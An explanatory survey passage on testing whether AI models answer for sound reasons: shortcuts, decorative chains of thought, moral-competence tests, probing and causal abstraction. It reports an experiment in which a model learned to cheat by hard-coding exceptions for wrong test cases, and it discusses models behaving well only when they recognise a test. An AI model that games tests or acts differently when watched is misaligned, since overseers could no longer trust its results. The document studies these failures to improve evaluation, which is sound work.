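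Newer models also reach correct answers by shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. It looked for cases where a model found an answer by searching, guessing or checking a remembered candidate when the problem called for a derivation. Among correct answers, the share that relied on such a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems, appearing in 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

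Some of these shortcuts are sound reasoning. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes from the number's sixth root, then tested nearby primes until it found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so the search proved the answer correct, and the model was right for a good reason, though not the one the examiner intended. Guessing a formula from a few cases is different, because the guess could easily have been wrong.

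A panel of AI models identified the shortcuts. When Ren and colleagues compared its decisions with labels from experts who had PhDs in the relevant fields, they found that it had missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. The panel found fewer shortcuts overall than the experts did, so they conclude that their figures are lower bounds. That doesn't follow for every model, because if the same error rates applied everywhere, the panel would overestimate the shortcuts of any model that used them in less than about 30% of its solutions. The very low figure for textbook problems shows that the error rates do vary, but nobody knows what they are for each model.

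The study's figures also imply that about 10% of GPT-5.2's shortcuts gave a correct answer, compared with 25% of its other solutions. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were about 43% and 42%.

The other solutions include honest attempts that went wrong, so this doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' assumption about sound reasoning. But a model that starts a derivation may not finish it correctly. If training changes how often a model tries each approach, its effect depends on how often each approach succeeds across all attempts, including failed ones. On problems like these, training Opus 4.7 by checking only its answers would give it almost no incentive to attempt a derivation instead of a shortcut.

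Ren and colleagues also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and let them say when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, the rate of shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. Correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but correct answers without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. This suggests the models had mostly used shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve otherwise.

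### Reasoning that makes no difference to the answer

Even a sound chain of thought may have no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to study this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML.

The first, causal importance, is how much the model's answer depends on what it has written. Yu and colleagues cut the chain of thought off after its first $k$ tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and made the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it then gives its original answer, and $p_T$ the probability after the full chain of $T$ tokens. Causal importance is the average difference between the two:

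$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model was already sure of its answer before it wrote anything, causal importance is close to zero.

The second measure, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning is clear enough to lead someone else to an answer. The researchers removed the final answer from the chain of thought and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

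Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only its answers. The causal importance of its reasoning decreased on 19 kinds, and the sufficiency of its reasoning decreased on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes and equations that led to the answer. On puzzles about rearranging a grid of numbers, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

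They suspected that the model could solve many of the puzzles without writing anything useful, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, the copy that wrote a chain of thought was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate after training than the copy that answered immediately. On the other puzzles, it was 18 points more accurate.

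Wen and colleagues' formula helps explain why the reasoning didn't improve on the first group. If a model's answer is fixed before it starts writing, a correct answer is equally likely after a sound chain of thought and a faulty one. Then $\alpha = \beta$, both average advantages are zero, and RLVR doesn't tend to favour sound reasoning.

As with Claude's mistaken account of how it adds, a useless chain of thought doesn't mean the answers depend on the wrong features. The model may still rearrange the grid correctly in its internal processing.

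The experiments mostly used small models and short puzzles, although the researchers also tested models with up to seven billion parameters. A model working on a long competition problem may have to write down intermediate results to use them later. The findings are therefore compatible with the gains that Wen and colleagues found on the AIME, but they show that such gains can't be taken for granted on tasks a model can do without writing down intermediate steps.

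### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

Faulty reasoning can cause trouble even when every output in the training data is acceptable, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems together with test cases, at least one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by making a special exception for the wrong one, which they counted as cheating. The experiment had three steps:

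1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions.
2. They had it write ten solutions to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked these by hand.
3. They trained the model on the honest solutions, but removed the instruction to cheat.

The trained model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. After training on honest solutions with the instruction left in, it cheated less often.

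They attribute this to training having reinforced the reasoning that accompanied the honest programs, as well as the programs themselves. Half of the chains of thought in the training data mentioned the test cases, about a third stated an intention to pass them, and a fifth noted that one was wrong. In one, the model considered writing a workaround for the wrong tests before deciding to start with the correct method. Training made the model more likely to think about the tests, and on new problems that sometimes led it to cheat.

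Commenters on the experiment offered other explanations, including that discarding the cheating solutions had changed the mix of problems. On some problems cheating is hard, so a model may talk about it without doing it, and such problems would be overrepresented among the honest solutions. The researchers replied that they had generated ten solutions to each problem to keep problems where the model often cheated. They would still have lost any problem on which it cheated all ten times.

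Another suggested explanation is that text written under an instruction carries traces of it, so training on that text without the instruction teaches a model to act as if the instruction were still there. Some traces of this kind affect only the model that wrote the text. These can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions also made the larger GPT-4o cheat more. Two other models, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training, but still more than when they were trained with the instruction.

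A third commenter distinguished two possible influences on what a model learns: the words it writes before its answer, and whatever inside the model caused it to write them. The experiment is evidence that the words matter but doesn't test whether their internal cause does. Several commenters proposed training on the honest programs without the chains of thought. If cheating still rose, the written reasoning couldn't be the main cause.

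Both versions of the training used the same kind of honest solutions, but cheating fell in the version with the instruction to cheat and rose in the version without it. A plausible reason is that training changes a model only where the text differs from what it would have written. With the instruction, the model would already have thought about the tests, so it would mainly have learned to stay honest. It seldom cheated without the instruction, so there it would mainly have learned to pay attention to the tests.

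This experiment trained a model to imitate selected solutions, whereas RLVR normally trains a model with the same instructions it had when it wrote its attempts. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat. But their result shows that judging outputs perfectly isn't always enough to produce the intended behaviour.

### Proofs that a computer can check

When a model has to write its proofs in Lean, there are almost no false positives because the checker verifies the argument itself, so the model gets no reward for just guessing that the theorem is true. Ordinary written proofs are harder to grade. MathOlympiadEval included 58 proof problems, and mathematicians had to read the solutions because there was no final answer to compare.

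If "reasoning" means the steps of the formal proof, then $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. When 30% of attempts are sound, the average advantage is +1.53 for sound attempts and −0.65 for unsound ones, and every rewarded attempt is sound. Checking the outcome also checks each step of the argument, so outcome-based and process-based selection select the same attempts.

A proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the one that people wanted to prove. Suppose a mathematician wants a result about right-angled triangles but mistypes a condition, so that no triangle satisfies it. Any claim about "all such triangles" is then true, and a model can prove it in a few lines. The proof would be valid, so training would reward the model for it, even though it relies on the typing error.

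The checker also doesn't check the chain of thought before the proof, which might contain a false idea that the model dropped but never corrected, or a plan unrelated to the final argument. If the proof is valid, RLVR reinforces that text too.

Valid proofs are still good evidence that something in the system responds to logic, because almost all sequences of steps are invalid and a long valid proof is very unlikely to arise by luck. But the part that responds to logic may be the checker. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and half of a model's suggestions for each step are invalid while the other half lead towards the conclusion. Without the checker, the model would write a valid proof about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. If the checker tests each step and the model retries the ones that fail, it needs about 200 suggestions on average.

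Together, the model and the checker would be right because each step follows from the ones before. The model would suggest steps that might be useful, and the checker would reject the invalid ones. Without the checker, about half the steps in an informal argument from the same model could be wrong.

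## Behavioural tests that tell reasons from heuristics

Most tasks have no proof checker, so researchers usually have to use a model's behaviour to infer what its answers depend on. Correct answers alone don't show why the model gave them, so a good test starts from a specific heuristic the model might be using. Researchers then look for cases where that heuristic and the right reason lead to different answers, as Pfungst did when he hid Clever Hans's cards from the questioner. For a chatbot that may be relying on the word "trick", such cases include the request for a trick-or-treat costume and the request to pass off a property deed as a birthday card.

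### How much a good score proves

Suppose testers think that a chatbot either recognises deception or relies on the word. They write ten requests in which the word is right only half the time. A chatbot that recognises deception (the competent one) answers each request correctly with probability 0.95, and one that relies on the word does so with probability 0.5. If the results are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations:

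$$\frac{P(\text{competent} \mid \text{results})}{P(\text{heuristic} \mid \text{results})} = \frac{P(\text{competent})}{P(\text{heuristic})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{10} \frac{P(\text{result}_i \mid \text{competent})}{P(\text{result}_i \mid \text{heuristic})}$$

Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of competence by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. For testers who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely, the final odds are:

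| Correct answers out of ten | Odds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 613 to 1 for competence |
| 9 | 32 to 1 for competence |
| 8 | 1.7 to 1 for competence |
| 7 | 11 to 1 for the heuristic |

If testers had started out thinking the heuristic was 100 times as likely as competence, they would favour competence only if all ten answers were correct, and then only by about 6 to 1.

Requests that both kinds of chatbot are equally likely to answer correctly don't help tell them apart. If each succeeds with probability 0.95, even a thousand correct answers leave the odds that the chatbot is competent unchanged. The most useful requests are those on which the heuristic nearly always gives the wrong answer. If the heuristic succeeds with probability 0.05 and a competent chatbot still succeeds with probability 0.95, each correct answer multiplies the odds of competence by 19, and three multiply them by 6,859.

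The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent. The testers would learn little more from ten requests for different trick-or-treat costumes than from one, because a chatbot could pass them all by learning that "trick-or-treat" is an exception.

### A test of whether one sentence follows from another

Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published an influential test of this kind in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They studied natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. Models such as Google's BERT did well on the standard test questions after training on a large collection of labelled pairs.

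McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on shared words. In the training data, when all the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first, the second usually followed from it. They therefore wrote pairs in which the first sentence contained every word of the second, but the second followed in only half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor", but doesn't imply it. They also tested two narrower versions of the heuristic. One is that a sentence implies any unbroken string of its words, which wrongly predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". The other is that a sentence implies any complete clause within it, which wrongly predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

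The models were right about nearly all the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, and wrong about most of the others. A model that was guessing would have got about half of those others right. Scoring far below half is much better evidence than scoring near half would have been that the models were following something like the suspected heuristic.

When McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to the training data, the models did much better. The original training data had therefore contained too few examples that contradicted the heuristic. But a high score after such training is harder to interpret, because a model may have learned to handle those types of sentence without learning in general when one sentence follows from another.

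### Puzzles that two rules can solve

A test can easily fail to separate two rules, as a puzzle in the 2025 Santa Fe Institute study shows. The intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle of a row, but Claude Sonnet 4 solved the puzzle by picking the colour with the second-smallest code number. Suppose the colours in a row are coded 2, 5, 8. Both rules pick 5. Now suppose a tester represents the middle colour by 9 instead of 5, a change that people looking at the coloured squares wouldn't notice. The row becomes 2, 9, 8, and the intended rule picks 9 while Claude's picks 8.

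Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which models seemed to depend on the standard number codes in the better-known ARC puzzles, on which ConceptARC is based. The wording of the stated rules is consistent with this, since the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often.

The models were also inconsistent. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles and classified each stated rule as intended, unintended or incorrect. The overall proportions barely changed between runs, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model may therefore find the intended rule for a puzzle on one attempt and a shortcut on the next. The calculation of odds above assumed instead that the chatbot always works in one way.

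In the larger set of puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues, the best model got 83% of the grids right on puzzles about the centre of something, but only 33% on those about counting. Models generally did better when the rule depended on positions in the grid than when it required comparing objects. This may be because they mostly work with cells and rows, or because counting and comparing are harder.

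*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, tried to score a model's understanding separately from its answers. The model attempted 160 ConceptARC puzzles three times each. A second model read only the reasoning and judged whether it showed a grasp of the puzzle's concept. The understanding and answer scores disagreed in 38% of the 480 attempts.

That figure combines false positives, where flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, with cases where sound reasoning was followed by a wrong answer. In the latter cases, the model understood the puzzle but then made a mistake, which is a reason to trust it more than its score suggests. The judge's errors could also cause some of the disagreement. If understanding and correctness always went together but the judge misread one attempt in ten, the two scores would still disagree 10% of the time.

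### Orbits and forces

Researchers can also test what a model has learned by teaching it something new. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with a model trained to predict the paths of planets. It predicted them very well, and the question was whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics in the process. In Newton's theory, a planet follows its path because of a force between it and the sun:

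$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. But a good prediction doesn't require any knowledge of forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows only Kepler's laws can predict where Mars will be next month.

Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the model a little further, this time to output the force on the planet at each point. They reasoned that how a model extrapolates from a few examples shows what it assumes. Suppose the examples all come from planets close to their sun, and the model must then predict the force on one of those planets at four times the distance. A model that already works with Newtonian forces should predict one-sixteenth of the force. One that has only learned that forces get weaker with distance might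 predict a quarter. Both models could fit the examples fairly well if the distances in them were similar.

The model's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the forces it predicted, they got one that made no physical sense.

This is good evidence that the model had no representation of force it could readily use for a new task, but weaker evidence that its orbit predictions rested on unreliable cues. Kepler's ellipses are reliable and almost exactly right for a single planet orbiting a star, but they fail when a spacecraft fires its engine or a third large body comes close. Whether a method like Kepler's counts as a heuristic therefore depends on the range of cases people want it to cover. The test also doesn't identify the method the model used, a question Vafa and colleagues raise themselves.

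### The same question sixteen times

A model that relies on the right features should answer correctly every time, even when irrelevant details change. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models this way on questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The exam contains 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original question and three variants, in which the researchers renamed things, reordered clauses or changed the layout of a picture while keeping the task the same. Each model answered every question six times. If it got $c$ of the six right, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

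$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

Pass^4 is stricter than accuracy. A model that answers correctly five times out of six has an accuracy of 83% but a pass^4 of only 5/15, or 33%. To score a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiplied the pass^4 scores for its four questions, which gives the chance of getting all sixteen answers right.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average for whole families was 85.8%. Weaker models fell much further, and the worst had a gap of 80 percentage points between solving a family at least once and solving it every time.

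The best models' mistakes must be concentrated in particular families of questions. If these models erred at random on 3% of questions, they would get sixteen in a row right only $0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$ of the time, and they did much better than that. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. A model that miscounts the mugs may correctly identify what to count but fail to detect the steam.

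People made mistakes on these questions too. Four people attempted each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of them had solved. Even so, 9% of the human answers to those questions were wrong, and reviewers attributed all of these to human error. These mistakes don't show that the people couldn't count. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

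Consistency alone can't show that a model has the right reason. A chatbot that refuses every request containing "trick" will keep refusing if a tester changes the names and the order of the clauses but leaves that word in. Changing a question tests only for heuristics that the change disrupts. In this exam, those include memorised answers and cues tied to a particular wording or layout.

### Moral performance and moral competence

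Testing for moral reasons is harder, because models are trained on a great deal of moral discussion and can imitate it. Haas and colleagues describe this difficulty in a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, where they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Moral competence is close to appropriateness-sensitive processing applied to morality.

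The main obstacle has been called the facsimile problem. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarises it, nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. Psychologists designed most existing moral tests to reveal biases in people, and models have probably been trained on those tests and on experts' comments about them.

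According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, they recommend instead that testers write questions that models haven't seen and can't answer correctly by imitation. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. This could happen if an infertile man had a son using sperm donated by his own father, since the man and his son would then be genetic half-brothers. Such cases are rarely discussed, while incest is often condemned, so a model that went by resemblance might condemn the family for incest even though no relatives had had sex.

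Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary each question in two ways, by changing details that matter morally and details that don't. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. It is no better on a Tuesday than on a Monday. The two kinds of change expose different heuristics:

| Change | Competent model | Model that condemns all lies | Model swayed by wording |
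|---|---|---|---|
| The lie protects a surprise party | Changes its verdict | Keeps its verdict | May change it |
| The lie is on Tuesday, not Monday | Keeps its verdict | Keeps its verdict | May change it |

A behavioural test should change both relevant and irrelevant details. A model that condemns all lies would pass a test that changed only irrelevant details, and a model that changes its verdict whenever anything changes might do well on a test that changed only relevant ones. If a model handles both kinds of change correctly across many new cases, that is positive evidence of competence, not just a failure to find a flaw.

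Models often fail tests that change only a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. The format of a question has no bearing on what is right, but Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same moral question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

These tests require agreement about which details matter. Nobody thinks the day of the week matters, but people from different cultures may disagree about whether it matters that a lie spares a family embarrassment. Haas and colleagues think testers may eventually need separate evaluations for different cultures. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

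### Finding what matters in a messy story

Even a new question can help a model identify the morally relevant features. A typical test scenario mentions only those features, uses words such as "steal" and "lie", and ends by asking about a dilemma. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find the relevant features without this help.

They asked six models and a group of ordinary people for advice about twelve published scenarios. Each respondent had to do five things:

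1. List the morally relevant features.
2. Say how important each one was.
3. Explain why it mattered.
4. Recommend an action.
5. Say what further information would help.

Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of these points. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of them, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

The second experiment used twelve new scenarios with irrelevant details and little moral language. In one, Ethan visits a home to decide whether a family can adopt a cat. It is a warm day, and a train passes. The floors are covered with boxes, and the three children are thin and have holes in their clothes. Ethan reports that the home isn't suitable for a cat. He tells his boss what he saw, and she says not to tell anyone else. The scenario never mentions neglect, so a respondent has to notice that the children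 may need more help than the cat.

This time several models did worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Kilov and colleagues report the results as log-odds, which can be converted into the percentage of comparisons in which a model's response would beat the human one:

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
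| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at judging how important the features were. The models were mainly weak at picking out what to reason about, as none differed significantly from people in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

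The reversal is real but modest, since even Claude's list would have won about four in ten comparisons. Both experiments also favoured people, because Kilov and colleagues used each model's first response but picked the best of several human responses to each scenario.

It is also unclear why the models did worse. The new scenarios differed from the old ones in at least three ways: the models couldn't have read them before, they contained distracting details, and they lacked moral vocabulary. Novelty alone would have hurt models that relied on remembered discussions, while removing words like "steal" would have hurt models that relied on those words, even in a familiar story. Testers could separate these explanations by making one change at a time, for example by adding only distracting details, such as the weather and a passing train, to the published scenarios.

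Another result raises doubts about the measure. In the second experiment, the assessors didn't rate responses from professional moral philosophers significantly higher than those from ordinary people on any of the five points. Philosophers may be no better at this, but the assessors were members of the public and may not have recognised a better analysis. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may also have influenced the ratings. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

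### What most moral tests measure

Scenarios like Ethan's are unusual. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical abilities of language models. The vast majority used scenarios that highlighted the relevant features. Most compared the models' verdicts with a supposedly correct answer, often without assessing the models' reasoning.

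Kilov and colleagues use an analogy from arithmetic to explain why matching people's verdicts is a poor test of competence. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would be bad at maths, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller.

Snoswell and colleagues recommend that testers use unfiltered information instead of tidy scenarios, and that they assess the quality and consistency of a model's reasoning instead of its verdicts. They also want tests of steerability, which is whether people can guide a model towards a different ethical framework. Using unfiltered information makes a test better at separating reasons from heuristics. Assessing reasoning instead of verdicts is less straightforward, because the reasoning a model writes may have no influence on its decision. A model that can be steered to argue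 as a utilitarian and then as a Kantian has shown that it knows both theories, but not which considerations it responds to when nobody is steering it.

One way to use both kinds of evidence is to check whether they agree. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Kilov and Lazar's research group, MINT, describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that compared the abstract values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgements about particular cases. People's abstract values explained 17% to 38% of the variation in their judgements about cases. For the models, the figure was 1% to 10%, although their answers within each questionnaire were about as consistent as people's. The models had apparently learned to answer each questionnaire without connecting the two. Both models are now several generations old, and the connection was fairly weak even for people.

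Low scores can also mislead, because a model that has the competence being tested may still fail if it misunderstands what the testers want. RIET Lab gave twelve leading models a test that required them to apply a moral principle and lay out the steps to a verdict. The scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the shortfall came from the required output format and the framing of the task rather than an inability to reason.

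### Heuristics that nobody thought to test

A test is evidence against a heuristic only if the heuristic could fail it. Suppose the chatbot relies on a long list of suspicious words and phrases, rather than on the word "trick" alone, and this list gives the right answer to 90% of the testers' requests. Ten correct answers still favour competence over the simple word rule by 613 to 1, but they favour competence over the longer list by only $(0.95/0.9)^{10} \approx 1.7$ to 1. The testers would therefore have almost no evidence against the heuristic the chatbot actually uses.

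Testers can reduce this problem by using many kinds of variation and by asking people who didn't design the test to look for failures. But they can't list every possible heuristic, and some that models use would hardly occur to a person, such as looking for the second-smallest colour in a puzzle with coloured squares.

### Test questions that models have seen

If a test question was in a model's training data, the model may have answered it correctly by remembering the answer. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and slightly changed their wording. The models' ratings then matched people's ratings significantly less well, though the size of the effect varied between models. One would expect this if the models had partly learned the typical responses to the published versions.

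Researchers can write new questions, but once published, these can end up in training data too. Kilov and colleagues printed their twelve new scenarios in full in their paper, so later models may have been trained on them. Mondorf and colleagues wrote new puzzles partly because the original ConceptARC had been public since 2023. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private.

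Keeping questions secret doesn't help if developers use the results to decide what to train. Suppose they test a chatbot on costume requests, find that it fails, add costume requests to the training data and test it again with new ones. The chatbot will probably pass. It may have learned to recognise deception, or it may have added an exception for costumes to the word rule. The second test can't distinguish these explanations, because training has selected for passing it. The developers would need a kind of case they had never used in training, such as a request for a magic trick.

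### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), and changing the questions may not rule out this explanation. Such a model follows the heuristic "behave well when this looks like a test", which gives the right answer to every question that looks like part of a test.

Suppose one model behaves well for good reasons, and does so in 99% of cases to allow for mistakes. A second behaves well whenever it recognises a test, but in only 20% of other cases. If the second model recognises half of the tests, it will behave well in $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 60\%$ of them, and ten good results will favour the first model by $(0.99/0.6)^{10}$, or about 150 to 1. If it recognises 95% of the tests, it will behave well in 96% of them, and ten good results will favour the first model by only about 1.4 to 1. These ratios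 assume that the second model recognises each test independently. If all ten tests share a feature that gives them away, they provide no more evidence than one test would.

A model can recognise a test without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that always suspects a test but never changes its behaviour would be as trustworthy as its results suggest. In Anthropic's own audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that this figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

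The problem affects moral tests more than coloured-grid tests, since a model has no obvious reason to use the intended rule for a grid only when it suspects a test. A story about Ethan that ends with a list of questions looks like a test, and it asks what Ethan should do, not what the model would do in his place. A model could give excellent advice about reporting neglect and still, as an agent handling a charity's email, delete a message about neglect because its instructions were to clear the inbox.

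Testers can try to disguise tests by copying the style of real requests, including their typing mistakes and irrelevant attachments. They can also present the same request with and without signs of a test and compare the results, though the comparison won't show a difference if the model treats both versions as tests. Developers can also monitor models in ordinary use, but users don't design their requests to separate one explanation of a model's behaviour from another, and often nobody knows what the right answer was. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

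## Tests that examine and alter the model's internal processing

A model that recognises every test can pass them all and still behave badly elsewhere. Its internal processing must differ from that of a model that always behaves well. Researchers who have a model's parameters can record every number it computes while it answers, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean and which of them the answer depends on.

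### Finding a feature and showing that the model uses it

The simplest method is probing. Researchers run a model on many inputs, record its internal state each time, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from that state. The classifiers trained to detect planted mistakes in OLMo-2's solutions were probes.

If a probe can detect from a chatbot's internal state whether a request is deceptive, that state contains information about deception. But the chatbot's refusals may still depend only on the word "trick". The chatbot might use the information for something else, such as predicting what a character in a story will do, or not use it at all.

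A probe can also output something that the network never computed. If the internal state stores three numbers but not their total, a powerful enough probe can learn to add them itself. Researchers have long debated how simple a probe should be to prevent this, and they never reached agreement, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

Researchers have to change a feature inside the model to learn whether an answer depends on it. They can switch off the neurons that seem to carry the feature, but this may put the network in a state that no input would produce. Activation patching reduces this problem by using a state from a real input. Researchers run the model on one input, copy part of its internal state, and insert the copy at the same place while the model processes another input. The experiment that moved the sum from "6+8=" into a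 question about months used this method.

Researchers could take the internal state that the probe classifies as deception, copy it into the chatbot's processing of a request for a thank-you letter, and see whether the chatbot refuses. They should take that state from the request to pass off a property deed as a birthday card, which is deceptive but doesn't contain the word "trick". If they took it from a deceptive request that does contain the word, they might be copying the chatbot's representation of the word instead. So interventions inside a model, like behavioural tests, need inputs that separate features that otherwise occur together.

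### A network that adds three numbers

Patching can show that one part of a network affects its output. Researchers can test a claim about the whole procedure the network follows by using causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm matches part of the network's internal state, so that changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

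Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A researcher proposes that it first computes $s = x + y$ and then $s + z$, and that a particular group of neurons holds $s$. To test this, the researcher performs an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on 2, 3 and 4. It answers 9.
2. Run it on 6, 1 and 5, and copy the state of the chosen neurons. If the proposal is right, they hold 6 + 1 = 7.
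3. Run it on 2, 3 and 4 again, but insert the copied state. The proposed algorithm predicts 7 + 4 = 11.

Other answers would show what else the neurons might hold:

| What the chosen neurons hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 |
| $x$ | 13 |
| $y$ | 7 |
| $z$ | 10 |
| $x + y$ | 11 |
| $x + z$ | 14 |
| $y + z$ | 8 |
| $x + y + z$ | 12 |

One swap could give the predicted answer by luck, so the researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that do so is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers studying large networks usually aim for an approximate match, and this accuracy measures how close the match is.

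Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the neurons hold the sum $x + y$, because the answer would also be 11 if they held $x$ and $y$ separately and the network added all three numbers later. To rule this out, the researcher would have to check whether a smaller part of the group carries $x$ alone. Swapping such a part would give 13.

In real networks, a quantity such as $s$ is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore convert a layer's activity into new coordinates, swap one of them, and convert the result back. They usually find the conversion by training it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

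### Which written steps affect the answer

Researchers can alter a written step as easily as an internal state. At Northeastern University and Berkeley, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, did this with eleven reasoning models. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far its confidence in its original final answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's true-thinking score is the average size of the two effects:

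$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_{\text{intact}}| + |E_{\text{changed}}|\right)$$

For example, suppose the model is 90% confident when the earlier steps are intact, whether or not the step itself is altered. When the earlier steps are changed, it is 60% confident with the original step and 20% confident with the altered one. The effects are 0 and 0.4, which average to a score of 0.2. The model doesn't need the step when the earlier steps are intact, but can rely on it when they are changed. This method scores each step separately, unlike the measure of causal importance described earlier, which covers a whole chain of thought.

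Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if changing it has almost no effect, using a cut-off score of 0.005. On MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps looked like careful checking. In one case, the researchers changed the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

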